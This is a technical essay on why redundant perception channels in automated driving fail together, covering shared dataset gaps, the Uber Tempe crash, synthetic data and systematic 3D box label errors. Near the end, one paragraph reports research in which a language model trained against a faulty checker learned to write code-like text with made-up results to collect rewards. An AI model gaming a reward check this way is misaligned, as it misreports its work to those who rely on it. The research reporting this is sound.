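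Wang and colleagues tested each detector alone, so they did not measure joint failures. In *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) counted 24 German datasets among the 191 whose origins they mapped. A developer could train two redundant channels on two of these datasets, with no shared recordings. Going by Wang and colleagues' results, both channels would probably draw boxes that are too small around American pickups. Because the channels would agree, comparing them would not reveal the error. If one had been trained on American data, they would at least disagree about the pickup.

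### Children and pedestrian detectors

Missing a pedestrian is a more serious error than drawing a box badly around one. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted the misses of eight pedestrian detectors, four general object detectors and four specialized in pedestrians. They ran pretrained versions from public collections on 8,311 street images from CityPersons (a set of person labels for the Cityscapes dataset), EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators had labeled the clearly visible people as children or adults.

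In the paper's 2024 revision, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. All eight missed children significantly more often, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. At night the averages rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. An earlier version of the paper had also reported more misses for people with dark skin, but the revision found no significant difference, with average miss rates of 29.7% for dark skin and 30.2% for light skin.

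Redundancy would widen the relative gap between children and adults. The two best detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, each missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, which makes children the hard inputs in the difficulty function. If the detectors' misses were independent within each group, which is a generous assumption, both would miss 0.27% of adults and 6.9% of children. The pair would then be about 26 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with about five times for either detector alone. Children were 2.9% of the people in the test images, but they would make up 14% of the people Cascade R-CNN missed and 44% of those both detectors missed.

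It is unclear whether training data caused the gap. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that small objects are harder to detect, and show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not test this explanation by comparing children with adults whose boxes were the same size, and they did not retrain any detector with more children. To check whether the imbalance between children and adults affected their result, they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. This check does not show how the imbalance in the training data affected what the detectors learned.

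The right remedy for a pair of channels depends on the cause. If the cause is a shortage of children in the training data, more recordings of children would help. If the cause is size, a second camera channel would also have trouble with a small, distant figure, even with excellent training data. A sharper camera or another kind of sensor might help more.

Children are scarce in the data. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, had annotators record the apparent age and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six datasets from Europe, the US and Asia. On average, about 1% were children under 14, and wheelchair users and riders of personal mobility devices each made up less than 1%. The figure for children is approximate because the annotators looked only at people who appeared fairly large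 in the image and disagreed about age in 3% to 8% of cases. Li and colleagues' annotators, who worked on other images and chose only between child and adult, put the share of children in CityPersons at 4.9%.

### What six public datasets cover

The datasets in the table are among the most widely used in automated driving research. Caesar and colleagues compared five of them when they introduced nuScenes.

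| Dataset | Place | Weather | Light | Rare road users | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | Clear | Day | Children 2.7% of people | Wang and colleagues; Fernández Llorca and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | No rain | Day | Children below 2.7% (CityPersons) | Caesar and colleagues; Fernández Llorca and colleagues |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 19.4% rain | 11.6% night | Wheelchairs and strollers labeled, but not part of the detection task | Caesar and colleagues |
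| Waymo Open | US cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco | Some rain | Day and night | Only four object classes | Wang and colleagues; Caesar and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | – | – | – | Liu and colleagues |
| BDD100K | US, including New York and the San Francisco area | Six weather conditions | Day and night | Children below 2.7% | Fernández Llorca and colleagues |

(The dashes are gaps in the table, not necessarily in Argoverse 2.)

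Some of these gaps are easy to fill with another dataset in the table. For example, a team that has only KITTI and Cityscapes has no night driving, which BDD100K would supply. Other gaps are common to all six datasets, none of which comes from Africa, South America or India. Li and colleagues found so few images with fog or snow in their test sets that they could study only rain.

A gap can also arise after labeling, as in the nuScenes row. The benchmark's detection task merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 labels. This removes wheelchairs, strollers, ambulances, police vehicles, animals and debris. Two teams that train their channels for the standard task will share this omission even though the labels exist, and the benchmark score will not reflect it.

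The nuScenes dataset includes night driving but does not seem to include enough of it. Liu and colleagues tested three published detectors on the dataset, two that use only lidar and one that combines lidar with cameras. All three lost about 45% of their score at night, compared with 3% to 7% in rain. Cameras are expected to do worse in the dark, but lidar emits its own light, so darkness alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The cause may be the small number of night recordings or a different mix of objects and places in the night scenes. Either way, a lidar detector trained on this dataset may not compensate for a camera's failures at night.

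Companies' private datasets may have the same gaps. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One research engineer said that most datasets capture sunny conditions and that models struggle in rain or at night. A testing expert at a carmaker said of unforeseen scenarios that "we cannot write explicit guidelines for them because they are unknown". These are opinions rather than measurements. But if several companies plan their recordings around the same known scenarios, they will tend to leave out the same unknown ones.

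### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

Channels can also share an assumption about the operational design domain (ODD), such as who the car will meet there and how those people will behave. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's automated driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

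The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her walking toward the car's lane. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane she was in. It did not recognize that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid braking for false alarms.

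Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The designers had not provided for people crossing in the middle of the block, even though the ODD included this street at night. Lack of experience does not explain the omission. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and its operator training covered jaywalkers. The investigators did not trace the failure to training data.

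A second channel with its own recordings and network could have helped if it had consistently recognized the woman as a pedestrian, because the software could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement. But if the channel's designers had also assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, it too would have placed her outside the car's path, even if it detected her reliably. The NTSB did not examine this hypothetical case, but it follows from how the system predicted paths, which applied one set of assumptions about where people walk to data from three kinds of sensor.

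The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and brake if one was on a collision course. It was built on a different basis from Uber's system, which switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but a British research center's track test with a crash dummy supported the results. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, left Volvo's braking on, and made its own software account for the possibility of jaywalking.

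### When another source helps

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of diversity as a countermeasure. They took a detector trained on thousands of German scenes from KITTI and trained it further on ten labeled scenes from Waymo Open, which raised its 3D score on Waymo Open from 11.9 to 70.9. In the other direction, detectors first trained on Lyft or Waymo Open needed only 20 KITTI scenes to match a detector trained from scratch on 500. A little data from elsewhere can close most of a gap that is local to one country's data.

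Adding more data from the same places is a weaker remedy. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo Open, rated the dataset 15 times as diverse as the largest earlier one with cameras and lidar, based on the area covered. All of that area was in the United States, and Wang and colleagues' detector still failed on German cars after training on 12,000 Waymo Open frames. Datasets have since become far larger. *STELLAR* (2026) describes training 3D detection models on more than 50 million driving examples, but still calls it unclear how well perception for automated driving improves with more data and bigger models. A dataset can have many frames and cover a large area but still leave out a particular kind of road user.

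Pooling datasets helps with objects that appear in every dataset but rarely, because it gives a network many more examples to learn from, even if the proportion does not improve. The six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined contain about 507,000 labeled people. If 1% of them are children, the pool has roughly 5,000 children, while KITTI alone has fewer than 200. Pooling does not help with an object that no dataset contains or that every team drops before training.

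It also matters which channel gets the new data. If a developer adds American recordings to both channels, both learn about pickups, but they also share any labeling mistakes in those recordings. Adding them to only one channel keeps the two more separate and lets that channel cover for the other's weakness on pickups, but for those vehicles the car then has little more than a single channel. That may be acceptable for a parked truck whose box is half a meter short. If neither channel has learned to detect wheelchair users, however, no division of the existing recordings will help, and the developer has to record new examples or generate them artificially.

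## Simulated and generated driving data

Artificial data can supply scenes missing from every recording, such as a wheelchair user crossing a dark road. But channels can also share the software that produces this data. If two channels are trained on the same three digital wheelchairs, both may fail to detect someone using a different kind.

### Several detectors in one simulated town

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how far the errors of several object detectors overlap in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They drove a simulated car carrying five cameras, mounted 30 centimeters apart, through one of CARLA's towns and collected 2,000 images from each camera. CARLA supplied the true bounding box for every object. One set of systems used a single small detector, YOLOv8n, on the views from up to five cameras, and another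 used up to five different detectors on the center view. They then added two more detectors from the YOLO family and tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of the seven detectors.

For each image, they listed every real object and every false detection that any version made. A version gets a false detection right by not making it. They then averaged two shares over all images:

- Cov_OD is the share of the list that at least one version gets right, or 1 minus the share that all get wrong.
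- Cer_OD is the share that all versions get right, or 1 minus the share that at least one gets wrong.

| System | Cov_OD | Cer_OD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| YOLOv8n, two cameras | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| YOLOv8n, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| FCOS and SSD (best pair) | 0.929 | 0.678 |
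| Three YOLO models | 0.869 | 0.733 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD (best triple) | 0.947 | 0.641 |
| Five different models | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Adding one detector of a different design helped about as much as adding four cameras, while adding one of a similar design helped much less. If both detectors in a pair are wrong equally often, the two measures give an estimated ρ of about 0.7 for the two YOLO models and 0.2 for FCOS and SSD. Architecture mattered far more here than in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, where the networks differed by a single layer.

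No voting rule can be right more often than Cov_OD, because a vote only chooses among the detectors' answers. If every detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to choose. If all of them report the same phantom car, none contradicts it. (A rule that averages boxes could in principle turn two misplaced boxes into a good one, but Nagao and Machida did not test such rules.)

Actual votes fall well short of this ceiling. Accepting any detector's box keeps both the correct and the false detections that only one detector made, and requiring unanimity discards them all. FCOS and SSD had the highest Cov_OD of any pair, but under the lenient rule their combined output scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.55 out of 1, slightly below the 0.57 that FCOS scored alone. With five cameras, the combined score fell from 0.52 to 0.39, partly because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the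 objects visible from the center.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real roads. All the detectors were tested on the same simulated cars and pedestrians, so a pedestrian that CARLA renders unrealistically could make them all fail, adding shared errors that real pedestrians would not cause. Conversely, anything missing from the simulator cannot cause errors in these tests. Nagao and Machida do not say what the detectors were trained on. Detectors like these are often pretrained on the same public photographs, which could account for part of the overlap in their errors. Nagao and Machida list the use of a single simulated dataset as a limitation and plan tests on real images.

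Results can change a lot from one simulator to the next. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-meter road with three curves, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, on average only 47% of those failures also occurred in the others. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%. They assume, reasonably, that a failure that occurs in all three is a real defect of the driving system.

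### What a simulator supplies and imposes

A simulator's labels are exact because the software placed the objects. Developers can stage crashes that nobody could safely record. They can also change one condition and keep the rest, for example by repeating a drive at night or with the camera moved 30 centimeters. In a redundant system, a channel trained on simulated data also doesn't inherit the mistakes of the annotators who labeled the other channel's recordings. It can still inherit flaws in their guideline if the simulator draws its boxes by the same rules.

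All users of a driving simulator get the same object models, rendering, sensor physics and traffic behavior. For a project in South Korea, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026, *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*) rebuilt recorded drives inside a digital copy of two urban districts and replaced each real car, bus and truck with the most similar vehicle in the simulator's library. The corners of the substitutes' bounding boxes were on average 57 centimeters from those of the real vehicles, and Lim and colleagues name the finite library as a limit on precision.

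A label check would not find this kind of problem, because the label fits the simulated vehicle perfectly and the error is in the vehicle itself. Simulated behavior can be wrong in the same way. If simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, every channel trained on them can learn the assumption that Uber's designers made in Tempe.

### How well synthetic training data works

Lim and colleagues trained one detector on several versions of the same scenes and tested it on real images. The restyled images in the table are simulator images that a generative model made realistic. Scores range from 0 to 100.

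| Training images | mAP |
| --- | --- |
| Raw simulator copies | 6.9 |
| Restyled simulator copies | 33.9 |
| Half real, half restyled | 36.1 |
| Real | 37.6 |
| All real plus all restyled | 38.6 |

The raw copies were nearly useless, even though they reproduced the streets and the traffic. Restyling them recovered 90% of the score for real images. But Lim and colleagues trained the restyling model on pairs of simulator pictures and real photographs of the same spots, so a channel trained on the restyled images has learned indirectly from those photographs.

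Synthetic data improved detection scores more when the real recordings came from outside the two districts. A different detector, trained on recordings from other parts of the country, scored 40.0 in the districts. Adding synthetic scenes from the districts raised its score to 51.0, higher than the 48.8 of a detector trained on real local recordings.

Other gains from synthetic data shrink when the baseline is trained for equally long. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, noticed that earlier studies trained on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as long in total as their baselines. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training on real nuScenes data alone, the detector reached 38.4 mAP, compared with 35.4 to 38.1 for four earlier generators. Their own method, which inserts digital objects into real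 videos, reached 38.7 with only 420 added samples.

The best mixture of real and synthetic data seems to depend on the task. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026), which covers objects such as electric tricycles and roadside stalls, detection worked best with half as much synthetic data as real data. More synthetic data made it worse, and unusual objects remained hard to detect. The paper cites another study in which the best mixture was 80% synthetic. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), which tests generated clips from NVIDIA, reports that the clips improved lane detection most, by 6%, when there were only 2,000 real clips. It also finds them most useful for night and extreme weather.

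All of these studies measured accuracy. None measured whether a detector trained on synthetic data makes different mistakes from one trained on recordings.

### One generator, several developers

Much of the newer synthetic data comes from world models, neural networks that learn from video how scenes develop and can then generate new footage. They don't need a hand-built library, but the footage they generate has the same gaps as their training videos.

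Collisions are one such gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave two published world models a starting image from each of 100 real accidents, taken between half a second and two seconds before impact, along with the path of the car carrying the camera. The models often generated a future without a crash. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, so the models had learned to predict safe outcomes for dangerous situations. The team's own model, trained on about 6,200 crash clips and routine driving, predicted collisions more accurately. If two developers used one of the older models to generate near misses, both could end up with channels that predict the other car will stop.

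Some developers have their own generator. Waymo (2026) adapted its World Model from Genie 3, a general model by its sister company Google DeepMind, and can simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road. Genie 3 was trained on a very broad set of videos, which Waymo says lets it simulate situations the company's cars have never encountered. The Decoder noted that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The World Model produces matching camera and lidar data, which creates a common cause of failure within a single car. If it gives the elephant the wrong shape, camera and lidar channels trained on the scene will both learn that shape.

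NVIDIA, by contrast, supplies its Cosmos models to anyone. At the launch, NVIDIA (2025) listed Foretellix, Uber, Waabi and XPENG among the first adopters. Not all adopters generate data with Cosmos. NVIDIA wrote that Waabi would use it to search and curate video, and that Wayve was evaluating it for finding rare scenarios. But with a later version, NVIDIA named Oxa, Plus and Uber as companies using Cosmos models to produce synthetic driving data, and NVIDIA (2026) added the carmaker Li Auto to the developers building on the platform.

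Several developers use generators from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, but their models are not identical. Plus, for example, trains Cosmos further on its own trucking data. NVIDIA has not disclosed in its announcements how much Cosmos footage is used to develop any car's perception system.

It can be hard to tell from outside when simulation products share a generator. Auto Connected Car News' *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026) reports that Applied Intuition, which sells development tools to carmakers, is integrating Cosmos into its data and simulation products. NVIDIA also announced that CARLA, which has more than 150,000 developers, would integrate a Cosmos model that makes simulated scenes look realistic. A team that trains one channel on CARLA and another on Cosmos might then be using the same generator for both.

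### How rare cases disappear

A generator may also be trained on generated data, its own or another model's, which can make rare cases vanish. Suppose one in 10,000 recorded scenes shows an overturned truck, and a generator reproduces this rate perfectly. A set of 10,000 generated scenes still has a 37% chance of containing no overturned truck. If a new generator is trained only on such a set, neither it nor any later generator trained only on its output has an example to learn from. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the best-known study of this effect, in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare events disappear first and the output as a whole later becomes narrow and repetitive.

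Model collapse happens when synthetic data replaces real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models do not collapse if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can still produce a worse model than real data alone, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Some of the apparent conflict arises because researchers use "collapse" for different things. Keeping real data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error may still settle at a higher level than with real data alone.

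If a developer keeps the real data but adds nine equally large synthetic sets that contain no overturned trucks, the trucks remain in the training data, but their share falls to a tenth of what it was. Deliberately generating rare events can correct this, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered toward dangerous scenes may keep producing a narrow selection of them, and that there is no standard way to measure what it leaves out.

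### One synthetic channel beside one real-data channel

Training one channel on synthetic data and another on recordings reduces dependence if the two channels find different inputs hard. A hand-built simulator has a fair chance of achieving this, because its gaps come from its library and its programmers, while the gaps in recordings come from where and when the cars drove. But a detector trained on raw simulator images may perform too poorly to compensate for the other channel's failures, as Lim and colleagues' detector did.

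The usual ways to improve a detector trained on simulated images reintroduce recorded data. Developers restyle the images with a model trained on real photographs, fine-tune the detector on real frames, or start from the same network as the real-data channel. To keep the two channels separate, they would need to take the photographs, frames and starting network from sources that the real-data channel does not use. They would also have to keep the simulator's scenes out of the real-data channel, even if those scenes would be useful there.

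The synthetic channel can reduce shared errors even if it is less accurate than its partner. In an invented example, two channels trained on recordings are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, so both are wrong on 3.1% of inputs. Replacing one with a synthetic channel that is wrong on 10% of inputs, but has a ρ of only 0.2 with its partner, lowers that to 1.8%. With these figures, the replacement no longer reduces shared errors once the synthetic channel is wrong on about a quarter of inputs. False alarms may make it impractical sooner.

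A developer could test whether ρ falls by comparing such a pair with two channels trained on real data, on real recordings that no channel, simulator or generator has used. The comparison should count joint failures separately for each kind of object, since a good average can hide a shared failure on one kind, such as wheelchairs. The simulator that one channel trained in would be unsuitable for this test, because that channel would be tested on the objects it learned from.

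A developer could check for a hidden link between the real-data and synthetic channels by removing every stroller from the recordings, then retraining the real-data channel and any generator that learned from those recordings. If the synthetic channel also gets worse at detecting strollers, the gap has reached it through the generator. To get real test images of dangerous situations, the developer could use the Wisconsin team's method of pulling a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a slow-moving research van.

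## Misplaced 3D boxes: systematic and random label errors

Unlike a simulator, annotators of real recordings must infer objects' positions from sensor data, and they can all make the same mistake. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes up to 2.5 meters out of place. The errors occur in the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and in a private dataset of the truck maker Traton, which employs most of the team.

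### How the error arises

1. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, so it detects different objects at different moments.
2. The dataset assigns a single reference time to all boxes from that scan.
3. The annotator fits each box to the lidar points without correcting for the object's movement between its detection and the reference time.

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the lidar detects it 30 ms after the reference time. By then the car has moved 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 meters, so its box is 0.9 meters too far forward. If the lidar detects it 30 ms before the reference time, the box is 0.9 meters too far back. Parked cars are unaffected. If a vehicle carries several lidars, one moving car can appear in several places within a scan, and Justo Miro and colleagues suspect that annotators pick one set of points arbitrarily.

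A reviewer would have trouble spotting the mistake, because the misplaced box fits the visible points well. The correct box would look wrong.

The team's correction method searches for the position, heading, speed, acceleration and turn rate of each object at each reference time. It uses these values to move the lidar points to where they would have been at that time. It favors boxes that contain many of the moved points, have those points close to their sides, and together form a path a real vehicle could drive. The method does not change the size of the boxes.

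The corrected boxes contained 17.5% more of the moved points than the original boxes in Argoverse 2, 30.5% more in TruckScenes and 28.0% more in Traton's data. This measure is biased in the method's favor because the method is designed to get those points into the boxes. The team had no independent record of where the vehicles were, so the 2.5 meters is the distance between an original box and its corrected version. They corrected only ten sequences per dataset. For Argoverse 2 they chose the ten with the fastest traffic, so errors across that whole dataset are probably smaller on average.

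### Which way the boxes move

In the published example frames, the box matches points from 30 ms after the reference time in Argoverse 2, but from about 35 ms before it in TruckScenes and 20 ms before it in Traton's data. The ten sequences from each dataset lean the same way as its example frame:

| Dataset | Lidar times relative to the reference | Usual error | Spread along the direction of travel | Spread sideways |
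| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argoverse 2 | 0 to 100 ms | Too far forward | 1.36 m | 0.55 m |
| MAN TruckScenes | −50 to 50 ms | Too far back | 2.54 m | 1.19 m |
| Traton | −50 to 50 ms | Too far back | 2.17 m | 0.69 m |

(The spread is three standard deviations.)

In Argoverse 2, every detection comes at or after the reference time. In the other two datasets, the lidars scan the left side of the truck, where most of the traffic is, before the reference time and the right side after it. The errors within each dataset therefore tend to go in one direction, but in the truck data the direction probably depends on which side of the truck a vehicle is on.

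The errors also grow with speed, as expected if timing causes them, but timing cannot explain all of them. In TruckScenes, a vehicle at the average speed of 13.6 m/s moves only 0.68 meters in 50 ms, while the standard deviation of the errors along the direction of travel is about 0.85 meters. The rest may come from ordinary annotator mistakes or from errors in the correction.

If detectors learn these displacements, a channel trained on Argoverse 2 will tend to place fast cars too far forward, and one trained on TruckScenes too far back. At 30 m/s, the offsets in the example frames are 0.9 meters forward and 1.05 meters back, so the two boxes would be almost two meters apart. A channel trained on Traton's data would be 0.6 meters too far back. It would roughly agree with the TruckScenes channel on a wrong position, even though their training data had no recordings in common.

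A lidar channel could easily learn the displacement, since it only has to draw boxes around the points as the annotators did. A camera channel trained on the same boxes could learn it too, although the error comes from the lidar's timing. Justo Miro and colleagues did not test either possibility, because doing so would require correcting whole datasets and retraining detectors on them.

They did test how sensitive a benchmark score is to misplaced boxes. They randomly moved the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation data, with the spread shown in the table, and scored VoxelNeXt, a published detector, against them. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop about twice the 2.3 points by which it had beaten an earlier leading detector. Consistent displacements may not lower the score in this way, because a detector can learn and repeat them, whereas it cannot predict random ones.

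### Why more data does not remove a bias

For the position of a box along the direction of travel, one can write

label = truth + b + noise

Here b is the bias, a displacement shared by all labels for the same kind of input, and the noise varies from label to label with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A network trained to minimize squared error learns roughly the average of the labels for similar inputs. With n independent labels, its error is b plus the average of n noise terms, which has standard deviation σ/√n.

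Suppose the bias b is 0.9 meters and σ is 0.5 meters. The random part shrinks to about 5 centimeters with 100 labels and to half a centimeter with 10,000, but the bias stays at 0.9 meters.

Now let two channels make errors e₁ and e₂. The average product of their errors is

- b² if they learned from separate labels with the same bias
- b² + σ²/n if they learned from the same labels

Splitting the data between the channels therefore removes only the shared noise, which is already small if n is large. The difference e₁ − e₂ doesn't contain b. As the dataset grows, the channels' estimates converge on a position that is 0.9 meters off.

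An invented example illustrates how a bias shared by two channels affects their failure correlation ρ. Suppose a box counts as wrong if it is more than 0.5 meters off. One vehicle in ten is fast, and both channels place its box with a bias of 0.9 meters. The other vehicles' boxes have no bias, and each channel adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 meters. Each channel misplaces the boxes of about 95% of the fast vehicles and 5% of the others, or 13.5% of all vehicles. Both channels are wrong on about 9.1% of all vehicles, compared with 1.8% if their failures were independent, which gives a ρ of 0.62.

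If the second channel has the opposite bias, none of these numbers change, because both channels are still wrong about the fast vehicles. But their boxes are now about 1.8 meters apart, so a comparison reveals the problem. Training on a dataset with the opposite bias thus makes the joint failures detectable without making them rarer. (A system that averaged the two positions would also get close to the truth.)

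In real labels, b varies with speed and timing. A network can learn only the part of b that it can predict from the input, and the rest acts as noise.

### Wrong classes

Class labels cannot be averaged, but a classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of input does something similar. Suppose annotators mislabel a share ε of the examples of a class, in a dataset with c classes. If the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, each of those receives ε/(c − 1), and the right label remains the most common as long as

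1 − ε > ε/(c − 1), which means ε < (c − 1)/c

With ten classes, the right label wins until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels go to one class, the condition becomes 1 − ε > ε, and the limit is 50%. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derived these limits for an ideal classifier and then tested real networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labeled test images of networks trained with CleanLab, a method that removes suspicious labels:

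| Share of wrong labels | Spread over five classes | All in one class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| 40% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| 60% | 81.7% | 21.7% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 4.5% |

The 50% limit applies separately to every kind of input that the network can distinguish, so a dataset can exceed it for one kind even though few datasets come close to it overall. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians in a dataset are pushing bicycles, and a badly worded guideline leads annotators to label all of them as cyclists. The error rate is then 1% for pedestrians as a whole but 100% for people pushing bicycles. A network that can recognize this group will learn to classify them as cyclists, and so will a second network trained on other recordings labeled in the same way.

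Oyen and colleagues tested a version of this on artificial two-dimensional data. They put the wrong labels mostly on points far from the true class boundaries, where the correct class was clear. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong.

### Random and systematic errors in trained networks

Early experiments, such as those in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), suggested that label errors do little harm. Later work has mostly confirmed this for random errors but found that systematic errors tend to do more damage.

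The closest analogue to a displaced box comes from medical imaging. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks to outline brain tumors in MRI scans. When they shifted every outline in the training data by 5 pixels in the same way, the overlap between predicted and true tumors fell by about 10%. With a shift of 30 pixels, it fell by about 53% for most of the networks. Random distortions, even unrealistically large ones, reduced the overlap by only 4% to 6%.

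That comparison favors random errors because Vorontsov and Kadoury drew a new distortion each time an image came up in training, so the network could average over many versions of one outline. A published dataset contains only one version of each outline. In driving data, *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) tests fixed errors by moving some training boxes four pixels vertically and horizontally, in random directions. Moving 10% or 20% of the boxes raised a pedestrian detector's error score only slightly, from 9.4 to 9.6 and 9.8 respectively, but moving 50% raised it to 12.3. The paper does not include a matching test with a consistent shift.

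For text, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared both kinds of error at the same rate. Their model sorts messages into categories, such as the department that should handle a support ticket, and was 86.9% accurate after training on 2,818 examples. They then replaced some of the labels, either with random wrong answers or with the wrong answer that the model already tended to confuse with the right one:

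| Wrong labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 86.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% |
| 20% random | 83.5% |
| 40% random | 78.1% |
| 20% consistent | 79.4% |

In this experiment, consistent errors in 20% of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in 40%. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the examples.

Consistent errors can be less harmful than this. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* that consistent errors degraded the outlining of heart structures in ultrasound images more than random errors did, but that a standard network still performed fairly well with up to half of the labels affected. They had chosen the affected images at random, so nothing in an image indicated whether its label was wrong, and the correct labels could outweigh the wrong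 ones. The timing error in driving data, by contrast, affects nearly every fast vehicle.

The contrast between random and systematic errors can be more extreme when a language model learns by trial and error from an automatic checker that rewards correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a model scored 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, though another model collapsed with 30% flipped. But in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026), a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code-like text with made-up results.

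This mechanism does not apply to ordinary perception training, where a network's output does not affect the label it is given. Another result from Egashira and colleagues is closer to the case of displaced boxes. Training stalled when a checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the correct number did worse, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers, apparently because it pushed the model toward consistent over- or underestimates.

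### When random errors are shared

Random errors also affect both channels if the channels train on the same records. The shared term in the derivation, σ²/n, is small only if similar inputs have many independent labels. For an object that appears once, n is 1. Consecutive video frames don't necessarily increase n, because one labeling decision can cover many of them, as in nuScenes.

Large networks can also memorize individual mistakes. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), networks reached 100% accuracy on training data that included deliberately mislabeled images, so they had learned every wrong label. Two channels trained on the same mislabeled examples could make the same mistakes on them, and probably on near-copies, such as the same parked truck on a later drive.

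The effect on new inputs is less clear. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that separately trained networks agree less with each other once they begin to overfit, which suggests that memorized errors affect each network's predictions differently. None of these experiments measured how often two channels fail together because of shared random errors.

### Finding a consistent displacement

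Many tools for finding label errors look for labels that do not fit the rest of the data, so they can miss boxes that are all displaced in the same way. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger et al., 2025) trained a network to find missing objects, wrong classes and invented objects, but not displaced boxes, and released 459 real errors identified in Cityscapes. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens et al., 2026) reliably found wrong classes in KITTI and another dataset by comparing image features, but position errors remained hard to detect.

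Relying on a trained network's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023), networks quickly become overconfident in biased labels. The paper's method compares predictions with a set of clean labels, estimates the bias and subtracts it.

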